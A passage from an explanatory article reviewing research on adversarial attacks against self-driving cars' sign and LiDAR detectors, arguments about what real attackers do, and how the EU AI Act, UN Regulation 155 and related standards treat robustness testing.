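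The same team then redesigned the attacks for the distances that matter to a braking car. The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average and reached 100% in several cases. The car's apparent resistance had been an empirical defence that nobody had tested with an adaptive attack. That resistance also depended on the car's settings. With gentler braking, one of the original attacks made the car run the sign in 20% or 50% of trials, depending on the tracking software. An older attack using a printed T-shirt was dangerous without a redesign, and the simulated car hit the pedestrian wearing the shirt in about 47% of trials.

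Commercial cars were harder to attack. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from four car models by popular brands, using attacks developed on publicly available detectors. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But the other two combinations worked every time, so the low average understates the risk to the affected cars.

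A likely reason is that these cars remember a sign, once they have detected it, until they have driven past it. To hide the sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. To fake one, it has to succeed only once. If an attack has a chance $s$ of success at each of $n$ independent moments, then

$$P(\text{hide}) = s^n, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1-(1-s)^n$$

For $s = 0.8$ and $n = 10$, hiding works 11% of the time and faking works almost always. In a more detailed model, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% down to 6.6% or less. The memory that protects real signs also makes false ones easier to plant. Similarly, some LiDAR detectors resisted attempts to remove real objects but accepted fake ones.

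Small perception errors can still cause unsafe driving. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated cars that share what they perceive, with one of them sending false data. The simulation shows how the rest of the driving software reacts to such errors, although the attack isn't at the sensor level. The attacker changed positions by no more than half a metre. Shifting a car from the next lane into the victim's lane made the victim brake on a clear road. Shifting a stopped car out of the victim's lane suppressed braking, and in the worst case the victim was still moving at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. The paper's defence flagged the attack in all 22 runs.

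A detector's failure rate is therefore a poor predictor of crashes, since a high rate can lead to few crashes and a low rate to many. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) cites earlier work that similarly found that small perception errors can cause disproportionately large control failures. A claim about a vehicle's safety needs a test of the whole vehicle, using attacks designed for the whole vehicle.

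### What attackers would rather do

This effort may be aimed at the wrong attackers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers of machine learning use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given these defences low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. They also looked at about 9,000 web pages from one month that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence. The great majority were unlike the training data. Of the rest, those they examined used decades-old tricks.

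Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers pick the cheapest method that works, so a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge can still be worth having. Only three of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 gave the cost of an attack in dollars, and none counted people's time. The team answers "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

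The evidence for the cost argument comes from phishing and spam, where attackers make thousands of attempts and leave records. An attack on a car might look like an ordinary software fault and never be recorded as an attack. Sensor-level attacks can also be cheap. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, plain mirrors were enough to cause hazardous driving in Autoware. The cost argument is a good reason to test cheap attacks first, but it doesn't show that sensors are safe.

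Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the argument into a formula. They assume that every attack fools an ordinary model and that a robust model does no worse on attacked inputs than on normal ones. If all errors cost the same and training is free, the robust model pays off only when

$$p\,A > z$$

where $p$ is the share of inputs under attack, $A$ the ordinary model's accuracy and $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust. PatchCleanser lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 83.9%, so by this rule it would pay off only if more than 1.06% of pictures were under attack. Few systems face that many attacks, and Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust models.

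PatchCleanser is easier to justify when an attack does far more damage than an ordinary mistake. If an error under attack did 1,000 times as much damage, PatchCleanser would be worth using even with only one picture in 93,000 attacked. For a car, the result depends almost entirely on the damage ratio chosen, and nobody has good figures for it.

Raff and colleagues prefer to change the system around the model. They suggest making users register before they can submit inputs, checking a random sample of predictions by hand, and retraining every few months so that old attacks stop working. Registration wouldn't stop someone from aiming a laser at a car from the roadside. Retraining could spoil an attack tuned to the old detector, but it wouldn't help against a phantom with all the points of a real car.

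### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must resist attempts to alter their output, through measures that include, where appropriate, protection against adversarial examples. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

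Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare their system's accuracy and how they measured it, but not an attack budget. The words "throughout their lifecycle" suggest that protection has to keep up with attackers, but the article sets no date or event that would require a new test. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the European Commission is to encourage. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), find shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the standards that will fill in the details.

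The duties don't apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even then, Article 15 will mostly not bind car makers directly, because Article 2(2) of the Act leaves type-approved vehicles largely to vehicle law.

That law includes UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity, which comes closest to requiring retests. Manufacturers must watch for new attacks, assess whether their protections still work against them, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the related engineering standard, they also rate how feasible each attack is. One of the rating methods considers the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment, using broad levels rather than numbers of points or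 pixels. ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, also deals with engineering processes. NIST's AI 100-2 from 2025 is a voluntary guide to terms and types of attack.

None of these documents requires a manufacturer to publish an attack budget, such as 1,000 false points. Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer can tell the authority every year that its protections still work, while buyers and outside researchers never learn which attackers it considered.
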